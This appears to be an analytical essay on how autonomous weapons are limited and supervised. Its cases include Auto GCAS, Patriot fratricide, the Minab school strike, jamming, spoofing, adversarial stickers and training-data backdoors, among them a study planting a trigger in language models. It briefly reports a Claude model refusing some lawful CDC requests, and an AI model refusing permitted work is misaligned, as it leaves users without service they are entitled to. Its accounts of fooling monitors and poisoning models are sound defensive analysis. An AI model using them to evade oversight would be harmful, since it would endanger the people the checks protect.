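Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives one fewer of each, while EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. These counts of successes don't show how often the system failed to prevent a crash or took over unnecessarily. The trials are more useful for that. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By the formula for clean trials, that supports a failure rate below about 0.18% per recovery,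 provided the tests resembled real emergencies.

The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. That order makes sense for a jet whose pilot often flies low on purpose and is usually right. For a drone searching for vehicles to attack near a village, preventing a wrong attack should probably take priority over not interfering, because a needlessly blocked attack usually means only a missed opportunity.

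### Limits for the example drone

Engineers could give the drone at least five kinds of limit.

| Limit | What the monitor needs | Fallback | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Position and a map | Turn back or abort the dive | Attacks on civilians inside the square |
| Time | A clock | Fly home or deactivate | Mistakes before the deadline |
| Number of attacks | A counter | Lock the bomb release | Mistakes up to the limit |
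| Target type | A camera or another sensor | Hold fire | Errors the sensor can't reveal |
| Radio link | A regular signal from the operator | Return, land or abort | Mistakes while the link works |

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it must end the engagement.

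Scharre (2023) notes that the original Directive limited only time and that the 2023 revision added the limit on area. But the revision also weakened the requirement for testing and training, which must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stay within its limits, where previously they had to "ensure" it. The Directive sets no maximum for either limit, so an hour over one valley or three days over a province could satisfy it, if that was what the commander intended. It doesn't specifically require a limit on the number of attacks or prescribe what a weapon should do when communications fail, though its reference to "other" operational constraints could cover both.

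A limit on the number of attacks reduces the harm a weapon can do even if it gets every target wrong. Suppose the reusable version of the drone carries six bombs but can drop only two before a person clears it to continue. A fault that made it attack everything it saw would cause two wrong attacks instead of six. But the limit applies to each drone, so the army would also have to restrict how many drones search at once.

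When its time limit expires, a drone with enough battery can fly home. A one-way drone may have to disarm itself where it is, and if that fails, it leaves a live warhead in a field, much like a dud from a cluster munition. If 2,000 one-way drones in a campaign found no target and 1% failed to disarm, people living there would be left with 20 live warheads.

Designers face a similar choice about what a weapon should do when it loses its link to the operator. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines, where there is no GPS and the radio signal can disappear. Its developers worked on making it retrace its path and land safely after a failure. An armed drone could do the same, although an enemy could then end its mission by jamming the link. Stopping is still the only fallback that keeps a supervised weapon under supervision, because an operator without a link can't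 call off an attack.

A fail-safe system goes into a safe condition when something breaks. The engineers' association IEEE (2024) published IEEE 7009, a standard for the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in general. The chair of the standard's working group describes it as a "requirement-based framework" (Wallace, in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*). A companion, IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, is still in development and will cover how to intervene when a system behaves abnormally.

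Designers have to work out what "safe" means for their weapon. A lift can stop safely, but a drone that stops its motors falls on whatever is below, and the Navy's idle boats became obstacles for other vessels.

### When the monitor fails along with the controller

Suppose the drone's controller is wrong in 1% of the attacks it proposes, and the monitor misses 10% of those errors. Out of 10,000 proposed attacks, 100 are wrong. The monitor blocks 90 of them, and the other 10 go ahead, which is 0.1% of all proposed attacks.

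Engineers who measured the two rates in separate tests can multiply them like this only if the controller and the monitor fail independently. If both use the same camera, glare that makes a bus look like an armoured vehicle to the controller may well do the same to the monitor. The next table shows the average number of wrong attacks that go ahead out of 10,000 proposed if the monitor misses every error with such a shared cause and either 10% or 1% of the rest.

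| Share of the controller's errors with a shared cause | Monitor misses 10% of the rest | Monitor misses 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 |
| 20% | 28 | 21 |
| 50% | 55 | 51 |
| 90% | 91 | 90 |

If only a fifth of the weapon's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor miss them, nearly three times as many wrong attacks go ahead as multiplying the two failure rates would predict. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other errors would barely help, so designers would do better to give it a different sensor from the weapon's.

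A fatal F-16 crash in Michigan in December 2020 shows how a danger can also disable the warning against it. The pilot became disoriented at night in cloud and went into a dive that steepened to about 90 degrees. His jet didn't have Auto GCAS, but it had a simpler function that warns the pilot when the ground is too close. That function depended on a radar altimeter on the jet's belly, which can't track the ground at extreme angles. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) found that he would have received no warning from this function.

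The jet also had an altitude alert based on air pressure, which works at any angle. It would have sounded if the pilot had set it to a suitable height, but investigators couldn't tell whether he had. The board attributed the crash to his failure to recover from disorientation, not to the missing warning.

A monitor can also be too strict. If the drone's monitor wrongly blocks 5% of the 9,900 correct attacks, the army loses 495 of them to stop at most 100 wrong ones. That may be worthwhile near a village, but soldiers under fire might disagree and look for a way to switch the monitor off.

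### Telling a school bus from a troop carrier

Auto GCAS has an advantage over a weapon's monitor because hills stay where the map shows them. The drone's monitor can enforce the edges of its square in much the same way, by checking the drone's position against a map. But a school bus can drive into the square after the commander has drawn it, and attacking the bus there would break no limit on area, time or number of attacks.

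To stop that attack, the monitor has to recognise the bus. A simple rule, such as blocking attacks on anything without a hot engine, would protect cold wrecks and parked tractors. But a moving bus and a moving troop carrier both have hot engines, and they may be about the same length and use the same road. A more discriminating monitor would need its own classifier, which would make it too complex to prove correct, and it still couldn't detect a difference that its sensors don't record.

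The same problem affects the drone's rule to hold fire when another person or vehicle is within 50 metres of the target. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checked the distance between a robot and a human worker. Simulation software can supply the worker's exact position, but a drone over a battlefield first has to detect the person, and it may miss someone under a tree.

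Designers can partly avoid the problem by using rules that depend on location rather than recognition. They could forbid attacks within a kilometre of any village, or on any road refugees are likely to use. The monitor can enforce such rules reliably, but they protect people only if the map is accurate. A monitor using the outdated data blamed for the school strike in Minab would not have stopped the missile.

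### The gun at Lohatla

Sometimes the most dependable limit on a weapon is a piece of steel that stops a gun from turning too far. On 12 October 2007, eight South African anti-aircraft guns were firing live ammunition at ground targets near Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun at the right-hand end of the line stopped working, and technicians repaired it. It then swung left and fired along the line, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

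The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that the guns had two modes. In electric mode, the barrels move within boundaries set by computer. In manual mode, which the soldiers were using that day, a clamp is supposed to stop the barrels moving from side to side.

Accounts of the burst differ widely. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) reported that the gun emptied its twin 250-round magazine. Lekota said one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second, which is implausible because it would mean at least 120 shots a second. A later report said the gun fired eight shells in two seconds.

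People also disagreed about the cause. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air-defence guns in the 1990s, suspected the software. He told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials, and that it had knocked down the steel poles and rope meant to restrain it. An expert from Jane's thought a jammed shell had set off other ammunition and spun the turret. He called the accident "not a robot gone out of control" (Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007)).

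The army's board of inquiry found a mechanical failure. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa. Police investigators also ruled out a software fault.

Young still maintained that somebody had been negligent, because the available information suggested that the gun was missing its end-stops, physical barriers that would have halted the swing and cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic power (Engelbrecht, 2008, *Software acquitted*). An opposition politician later said that the gun did have fixed pins to limit its firing area, and demanded that the government publish the inquiry's full report (Politicsweb, *Release Lohatlha Report*).

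The board's explanation is the best supported, but a strong enough end-stop would have kept the barrels pointing away from the other crews whether the fault lay in the software, a pin or a jammed shell. A software boundary might have failed, because software can't hold a gun in place through a broken connection.

The example drone could have physical limits too. A small battery keeps it from flying far beyond its square, even if its navigation fails. Loading two bombs instead of six limits the number of attacks without relying on a counter. A separate timer, with its own power supply, could cut the circuit to the warhead when the mission is due to end. These measures also make the drone less useful. For example, a small battery shortens every search, including those that would have found a tank.

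## What human supervision can and cannot catch

Limits on area, time and number of attacks won't stop the example drone from hitting a school bus inside its square. A person watching the camera picture might prevent the strike, if the picture shows what is wrong and the person has time to act.

### Approving, watching and setting the task

People can approve each attack, watch the weapon and stop it, or only set its task beforehand. The table applies these arrangements to the example drone, assuming its dive takes 20 seconds.

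| | Approving each attack | Watching and stopping | Setting the task beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must see | The vehicle and its surroundings | Every drone's choice as it happens | Maps, recent pictures, reports of civilians |
| What they must understand | Whether this vehicle is a lawful target now | What the software is about to do, and how it could be wrong | How the software behaves, and who might enter the square |
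| What they must do | Approve or reject | Notice a mistake and order a stop | Choose the area, hours and target types, and decide whether to launch |
| Time available | Perhaps 20 seconds, or longer if the target stays put | Less than 20 seconds | Minutes or hours before launch, none afterwards |
| If they do nothing | No attack | The attack goes ahead | The attack goes ahead |

An operator watching the 20-second dive may have only 17 seconds to look at the right screen, recognise the bus and press the button. The drone can't pull up in the last second, and delays in the video and radio link might use up another two. Approving an attack is easier for the operator, because the drone prompts them for a decision and waits for it.

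The last row of the table matters more when radio links are jammed. A drone that needs an operator's approval to attack can't attack without a link, but one that an operator only watches will carry on unless it was designed to stop when the link fails.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot, an American air-defence system, has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, crews had instructions not to use the automatic mode. They began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for people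 to control each step.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, wrote a paper in 1992 about the dangers of relying on automation in air defence. The Army kept using the automatic mode and reduced its crews' training and experience.

In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew had permission to fire at such missiles in self-defence and shot the plane down, killing both airmen. The Tornado carried a transponder that should have identified it as friendly by answering a coded radio query. The National Interest's *Fact* reports that the British ultimately blamed a fault in this equipment. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire*, adds that the battery lacked full communications and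 had about 60 seconds to decide. The next day an American pilot mistook another Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the first available launcher fired because the batteries were still in automatic mode. With no missile to find, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

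The operators had seen a ballistic missile on their screens, and Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. An Army board found that the officer had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers the finding hindsight bias. It also seems harsh to punish an officer for misunderstanding a check that commanders improvised during a war.

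American Patriot units fired at 11 targets in the war, and two of them were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition sorties over the same 30 days. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, but 18% of the engagements were wrong because friendly aircraft so greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. The system engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success.

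### Why the crews trusted it

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information didn't reach operators' training. The organisation's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, so crews could master the routine without learning to recognise when the computer was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

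The crews also had little other information to rely on. In earlier tests and exercises, aircraft transponders had jammed because too many radars were querying them at once, according to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board found that air-defence systems shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". An operator who doubted the computer's label might have had no other source to check it against.

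The Board recommended fixing the transponders, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, sharing radar data better and giving operators more control. It also wanted training to include confusing and surprising scenarios. Hawley recommended rethinking the operator's role and making the crews much more expert. The Air Force had already acted more drastically by requiring its own approval for every Patriot shot. This rule prevented further accidents, but it also largely took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Fortunately, there were no more missiles to intercept.

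By 2017 the Army had added oversight and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it had not made training much longer. Similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not go as scripted. Hawley had come to think that it was, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. He had been warning about Patriot for years and may be inclined to see the accidents as proof that he was right, but the Army's board and the Defense Science Board made much the same criticisms.

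### When the computer was right

A person had to approve the shot that destroyed Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and one associated it with a military transponder code. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles with the captain's authorisation, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

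The US Navy's inquiry into the Vincennes found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, and that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted it to fit the attack they expected. An automatic comparison of altitudes might have helped by contradicting them. With Patriot, the computer was wrong and the operators believed it. Giving operators more control, as the Defense Science Board proposed, would reduce mistakes like Patriot's but could allow more like the one on the Vincennes.

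### Attention and automation bias

Watching for rare events is hard. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps, and to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that. Someone supervising the example drone would have a similar job, watching for a rare mistaken attack. After the accidents of 2003, the general in charge of Patriot training described the crews' work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

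Automation bias is unwarranted reliance on an automated system. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, or to follow a recommendation that other evidence contradicts. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with students in a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that accurately showed what was happening, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

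In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to targeting, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI tended slightly to distrust it, while those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore lead soldiers to trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice.

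None of these volunteers was at war, and trained operators may do better, though the trained Patriot crews made the same kind of error. People were still of some use as a check in the experiments, since the students with the aid caught more than half of what it missed.

An army can test how often its operators catch the software's mistakes. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. Drone operators could similarly receive false proposals to attack buses, with a separate lock to prevent a real attack. By the formula for clean trials, an operator who rejects 29 of these in a row has shown with 95% confidence a miss rate below 10%. The army can't learn this from ordinary approvals, because if 1% of the software's proposals are wrong, someone who approves everything without looking is still right 99% of the time.

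### Fifty drones and one operator

If 50 drones each propose one attack every ten minutes, their operator receives five proposals a minute. An operator who needs 20 seconds to examine each proposal can handle only three a minute. After an hour, the operator has examined 180 of the 300 proposals, and the newest one will wait 40 minutes, by which time a target vehicle has probably gone.

Adding operators helps, but two are barely enough. The table assumes that proposals arrive at random and that review times vary widely around the 20-second average.

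| Operators | Share of time spent reviewing | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of it | Keeps growing |
| 2 | 83% | 45 seconds |
| 3 | 56% | 4 to 5 seconds |

An army short of staff might tell its single operator to work faster. To keep up, the operator would have to review each proposal in 12 seconds, with no breaks. The operator would have good reason to accept whatever the software suggested, and the drones would in practice be choosing their own targets even though a person approved each attack. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes witnesses at a congressional hearing in September making a similar point, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

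If the operator watches attacks instead of approving them, the drones don't queue for approval, but mistakes are harder to catch. If each dive lasts 20 seconds, about four in five begin while at least one other drone is already diving. The operator then has to divide the 17 usable seconds between two or more screens.

The army could instead require human approval only when the drones' software has low confidence in a target. That would greatly reduce the workload, but it depends on well-calibrated confidence scores. If the software classified the bus as a troop carrier with 99% confidence, the drone could strike it without human approval.

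Some attacks come too fast for people to supervise each engagement. Hawley accepts that defending against many ballistic missiles at once needs a high level of automation, and that operators who intervene too much could make the defence worse. In such cases, people must decide beforehand when to switch on the automatic mode and which aircraft to keep out of the area.

### What people and AI did before the Minab strike

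In March 2026, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people for the attack on the school in Minab. Officials later told Bloomberg that Pentagon investigators had concluded that over-reliance on AI also contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. The Pentagon had not released the investigators' report by mid-October, so what follows relies on leaks.

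Several of the failures were human. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Senior commanders were in a hurry to supply targets at the start of the war, so they bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, according to CNN's sources in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that no civilian-harm specialist had reviewed the site and that the Pentagon had cut the teams that do this work.

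AI's role is less clear. Palantir's Maven Smart System helped staff do in minutes much of the target preparation that had taken hours. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. The available reporting doesn't establish that AI chose the school by itself. The head of US Central Command said people kept final authority over what to attack.

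Reports that some staff waited for a warning and that commanders ignored warnings could both be true if different people were using different parts of the system, but outsiders can't tell from the leaks. Either way, requiring a person's approval didn't save the school. Semafor notes that reviewers with old information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite pictures with earlier ones.

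A reviewer therefore needs information that the targeting software doesn't already depend on, just as a run-time monitor needs its own sensor. Software could supply some of this information. Palantir has since added a tool that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and it has reportedly found some. Several targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public maps, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. Such a check might well have raised an alarm at Minab, where the school operated openly. Somebody would still have had to act on the alarm, and commanders apparently failed to act on the warnings they had.

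### Who can refuse

Amodei told CBS News that his worry about oversight was that a few people could command millions of drones. Human supervisors could be valuable here even if they catch few targeting errors, because each could refuse to take part. If the law limited each person to supervising 50 drones, a fleet of ten million would need 200,000 supervisors.

If ten million drones each had a human supervisor and a tenth of the supervisors refused an illegal order, the other nine million drones would still attack. A stronger check would require several people to all agree before any drones launched. Suppose each person has a 10% chance of refusing a particular illegal order, independently of the others. With two people, the chance that at least one refuses is 19%, and with 20 it is 88%. But a leader planning an atrocity would try to appoint 20 loyal people, so the approvers would have to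 come from institutions the leader doesn't control. This check would also let one person block a lawful defence, so it suits decisions that can wait, such as sending a fleet into a city, much better than stopping incoming missiles.

People who can refuse an order also need to know what they are agreeing to. An operator with 12 seconds per picture may see a van, a doorway or a man in a street and not realise that the operation is an attack on protesters. Someone who sees the order, with its area, target types and stated purpose, has a much better chance of recognising that it is illegal. This kind of oversight therefore matters most when people set the task, although checks at that stage cannot catch a bus that later drives into the target area.

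Punishing people afterwards might deter some illegal orders, but a large automated fleet leaves fewer witnesses than an army does. Armies would need records that commanders could not tamper with, showing who set each task, who approved it and what warnings they saw. They would also need to investigate more than the last person to operate the weapon. In the Patriot case, the recommended reprimand was for an officer at battalion headquarters, though many of the causes were decisions about design and training that others had made years earlier.

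The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible whatever automated tool they use. That is hard to enforce if outsiders cannot find out what they did. After the Minab strike, Central Command restricted access to the interviews with those involved, and by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the usual full intelligence review, according to Cohen. An American official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace that review. A House bill described in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report within 30 days of completing the investigation. But in October the Pentagon was still calling the investigation ongoing, although other officials said it had been all but complete for several months.

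## Protecting the weapon against interference

Suppose the example drone makes an unintended engagement on 0.1% of sorties in trials where nobody interferes with it. In combat, the enemy finds a trick that causes such an engagement 80% of the time, and uses it on 5% of sorties. The overall rate is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 4.1%, which is 41 times the rate in the trials. More trials of the same kind wouldn't have revealed this, because the 5% depends on how hard the enemy tries and the 80% on a trick the testers may never have thought of.

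An enemy usually wants the weapon to miss, but it might gain more from a mistaken strike on civilians or allies. In a June letter to Hegseth, Senator Gallego's office (2026) points out that an ally might respond to such a strike by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. Adversaries would therefore have a reason to cause such a strike.

An enemy would have many ways to interfere with an autonomous weapon. Nathaniel Bastian manages research on attacking military AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He argues in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that security work has focused too much on the AI model, when an enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, sensors, data and communication links.

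### Jammed links and false positions

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with noise, and both sides in Ukraine do it every day. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, from all causes, and that Russia had at least one major electronic-warfare system for every 10 km of front. Drones can resist jamming by changing frequency or using directional antennas. Some now trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. The cable can't be jammed, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag.

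Someone who hijacks a drone's control link can give it orders. Police forces already buy equipment that takes control of common commercial drones and lands them. Encryption makes this much harder, but armies haven't always used it. In 2009 American officials acknowledged that insurgents in Iraq had watched live video from Predator drones, though the insurgents hadn't controlled the aircraft. The main drawback of encryption is the work of getting secret keys to every unit and replacing the keys when the enemy captures one.

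An enemy can also broadcast false satellite signals, which make a receiver calculate the wrong position. Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas used such signals to make a small helicopter drone descend in a 2012 test, and to steer a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean a year later. Both tests used civilian receivers and had the owners' consent. Jamming has also disrupted satellite navigation in combat. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that, by Ukraine's own assessments, the share of American Excalibur guided shells hitting their targets had fallen below 10% before Ukraine stopped using them.

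For the example drone, a false position is more dangerous than no position. If its navigation unit is wrong by 3 km, the run-time monitor will enforce the edges of the wrong square, which may contain a village. Engineers can use encrypted military signals and check the satellite position against motion sensors and images of the ground. But motion sensors drift, and cloud can hide the ground, as the HX-2's crew found. The drone should abort if the sources disagree, so the enemy can still force it to abort by interfering with them.

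### Whether the drone should have a radio link

A communications link lets an operator recall the drone, but an enemy can jam or hijack the link. Removing it prevents both attacks, but then nobody can stop the drone after launch.

Suppose an army flies 1,000 drone sorties, and the drones would make 10 wrong attacks if nobody intervened. An operator with a working link stops 60% of these attacks. The table compares three designs under moderate and heavy jamming, assuming that jamming is equally likely on every sortie.

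| Design | Sorties abandoned, 40% jammed | Wrong attacks, 40% jammed | Sorties abandoned, 90% jammed | Wrong attacks, 90% jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link, abort if it fails | 400 | 2.4 | 900 | 0.4 |
| Link, carry on if it fails | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 9.4 |
| No link | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Under heavy jamming, a drone that carries on without its link is hardly safer than one that never had a link. An army could still describe it as operator-supervised, although nobody could stop it on nine sorties in ten. A drone that aborts when it loses its link remains under supervision but is nearly useless. Commanders will therefore face the most pressure to give up supervision where the enemy jams most.

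Designers can make hijacking less dangerous by restricting what the control link can do. If the drone accepts orders to stop but never a new target or a larger search area, a forged order would only end the mission, much as jamming would. But the restriction also stops the commander from redirecting the drone to a better target.

A communications link is more useful on long missions. When a drone searches for only half an hour, an army has little time to discover a mistake and recall the drone, even with a link. A weapon that searches for days could still be in the air when a ceasefire begins or refugees arrive, and the army would need a link to recall it.

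### Objects made to deceive a classifier

In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. The classifier they were attacking misread the sign in about 85% of the frames, but they had full access to that classifier.

Simpler deceptions can work too. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a DARPA robot that engineers had spent days training to spot people walking. Eight US Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted across the ground and two hid under a cardboard box. This anecdote concerns one experimental system, but the Marines fooled it without any special knowledge of its software.

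DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019. The programme produced public testing tools and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patterns placed in public locations. The patterns were designed to make software detect objects that weren't there. Many stopped working in uncontrolled surroundings, but some still worked, occasionally even against software their designers had no access to.

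The usual defence is to train a classifier on images manipulated to fool it. In a well-known 2018 experiment with small photographs in ten categories, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT found that an ordinary network was right about 95% of the time on normal pictures and less than 4% on manipulated ones. After the special training, its accuracy rose to 46% on manipulated pictures but fell to 87% on normal ones. By 2024 the best published results on this test had risen to about 94% on normal pictures and 74% on manipulated ones. However, the test allows only very small changes to each picture, and an enemy could make larger ones.

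A second type of sensor makes the weapon harder to deceive, because paint that fools a camera may not fool a thermal imager. It also adds weight and expense, and an enemy can try to deceive both sensors.

It is uncertain how well any of this carries over to a battlefield. DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a newer programme, explains that attacks on AI have mostly taken place in simulations or tightly controlled settings, so the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The programme is meant to build a team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions. The plan was to spend nine months on self-driving ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the vehicles carry cameras and laser scanners, the drones carry ordinary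 and thermal cameras, and the attackers must consider several sensors at once.

DARPA's descriptions of SABER include no results. Until it publishes some, it would be wrong to assume either that stickers can defeat any drone or that the defences work.

### Corrupted data and compromised updates

Someone who can alter a classifier's training data may be able to plant a hidden trigger, a pattern that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier would otherwise behave normally, so it could pass all the tests described in earlier sections unless a tester happened to use the trigger.

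Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in 2023 that an attacker could have altered 0.01% of a large public collection of pictures for about $60. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the British AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute placed 250 documents in language models' training data to plant a trigger that made the models write nonsense. Larger models needed no more documents than smaller ones. These studies show that such attacks are affordable, but not that anyone has used one against a weapon.

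An army can protect itself by recording where every picture came from and training only on pictures it trusts. That leaves it with fewer pictures, so the classifier may make more ordinary mistakes. Even the army's own footage isn't entirely safe, because an enemy that knows drones learn from battlefield video can stage scenes for the camera.

Attacks through suppliers and updates have succeeded on a large scale. In 2020 hackers whom the American government linked to Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, and about 18,000 customers installed it. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, attackers got into the network that the satellite company Viasat used to manage its modems, and disabled tens of thousands of them with the network's own commands.

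Armies can reduce this danger by testing each update themselves before installing it. But testing delays the update, which is a problem when the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks.

### Captured weapons

In December 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone largely intact and later built aircraft modelled on it. If an autonomous weapon is captured, its software may be more useful to the enemy than the aircraft itself. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) says that researchers who deceive AI in laboratories usually have complete control of the data and access to the system's inner workings. An enemy with a captured drone could gain much of the same access and repeatedly test disguises against its classifier without flying a mission. If an army launches 50,000 one-way drones and 1% land intact, the enemy could collect as many as 500.

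Secrecy about a weapon won't last long once an army uses it in large numbers. So DARPA gives the attackers in its SABER program different amounts of information about the systems they attack, which should show how much a weapon's security depends on secrecy.

Designers can encrypt the drone's memory and have the drone erase the encryption keys if someone opens the case. This makes repairs harder, and a rough landing might trigger the erasure. Investigators would also lose the recordings they need after a mistaken attack, unless the drone had already transmitted them.

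### Whether a supplier could disable the weapon

A supplier that controls a weapon's software can interfere with it without having to break in. The Defense Department accused Anthropic of being able to exploit such control. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He called this "reasonably likely" in a court declaration on 17 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that he dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later, and discussed only the risk from updates.

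Lin's finding that Anthropic has no remote access to deployed models rests on testimony from Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public-sector business. He testified that a deployed model is static, and that to update it the company must train a new model to replace it completely. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores.

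The government did not rebut this evidence. At a hearing in March, according to S&P Global, it conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the model without the Department's consent, though it said an audit was under way. It later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern" and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version of the model.

That possibility is harder to dismiss on technical grounds, because testing can miss a hidden trigger, but it applies to every supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that many defence IT vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would. The D.C. Circuit, ruling on the other designation, thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills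 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

A model can also fail its users without sabotage. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If a model refused a lawful order during a missile attack, it would affect the crew much as if somebody had switched the model off. Testers can look for such refusals beforehand, but only with the kinds of order they think to try.

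In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has the capability to disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or to change it materially without the government's approval. Focusing on capability makes sense because a supplier's intentions can change after it signs a contract. But the memorandum lets agencies meet this requirement "through contractual clauses or other means", and a clause that forbids a supplier to use an off switch does not remove the switch.

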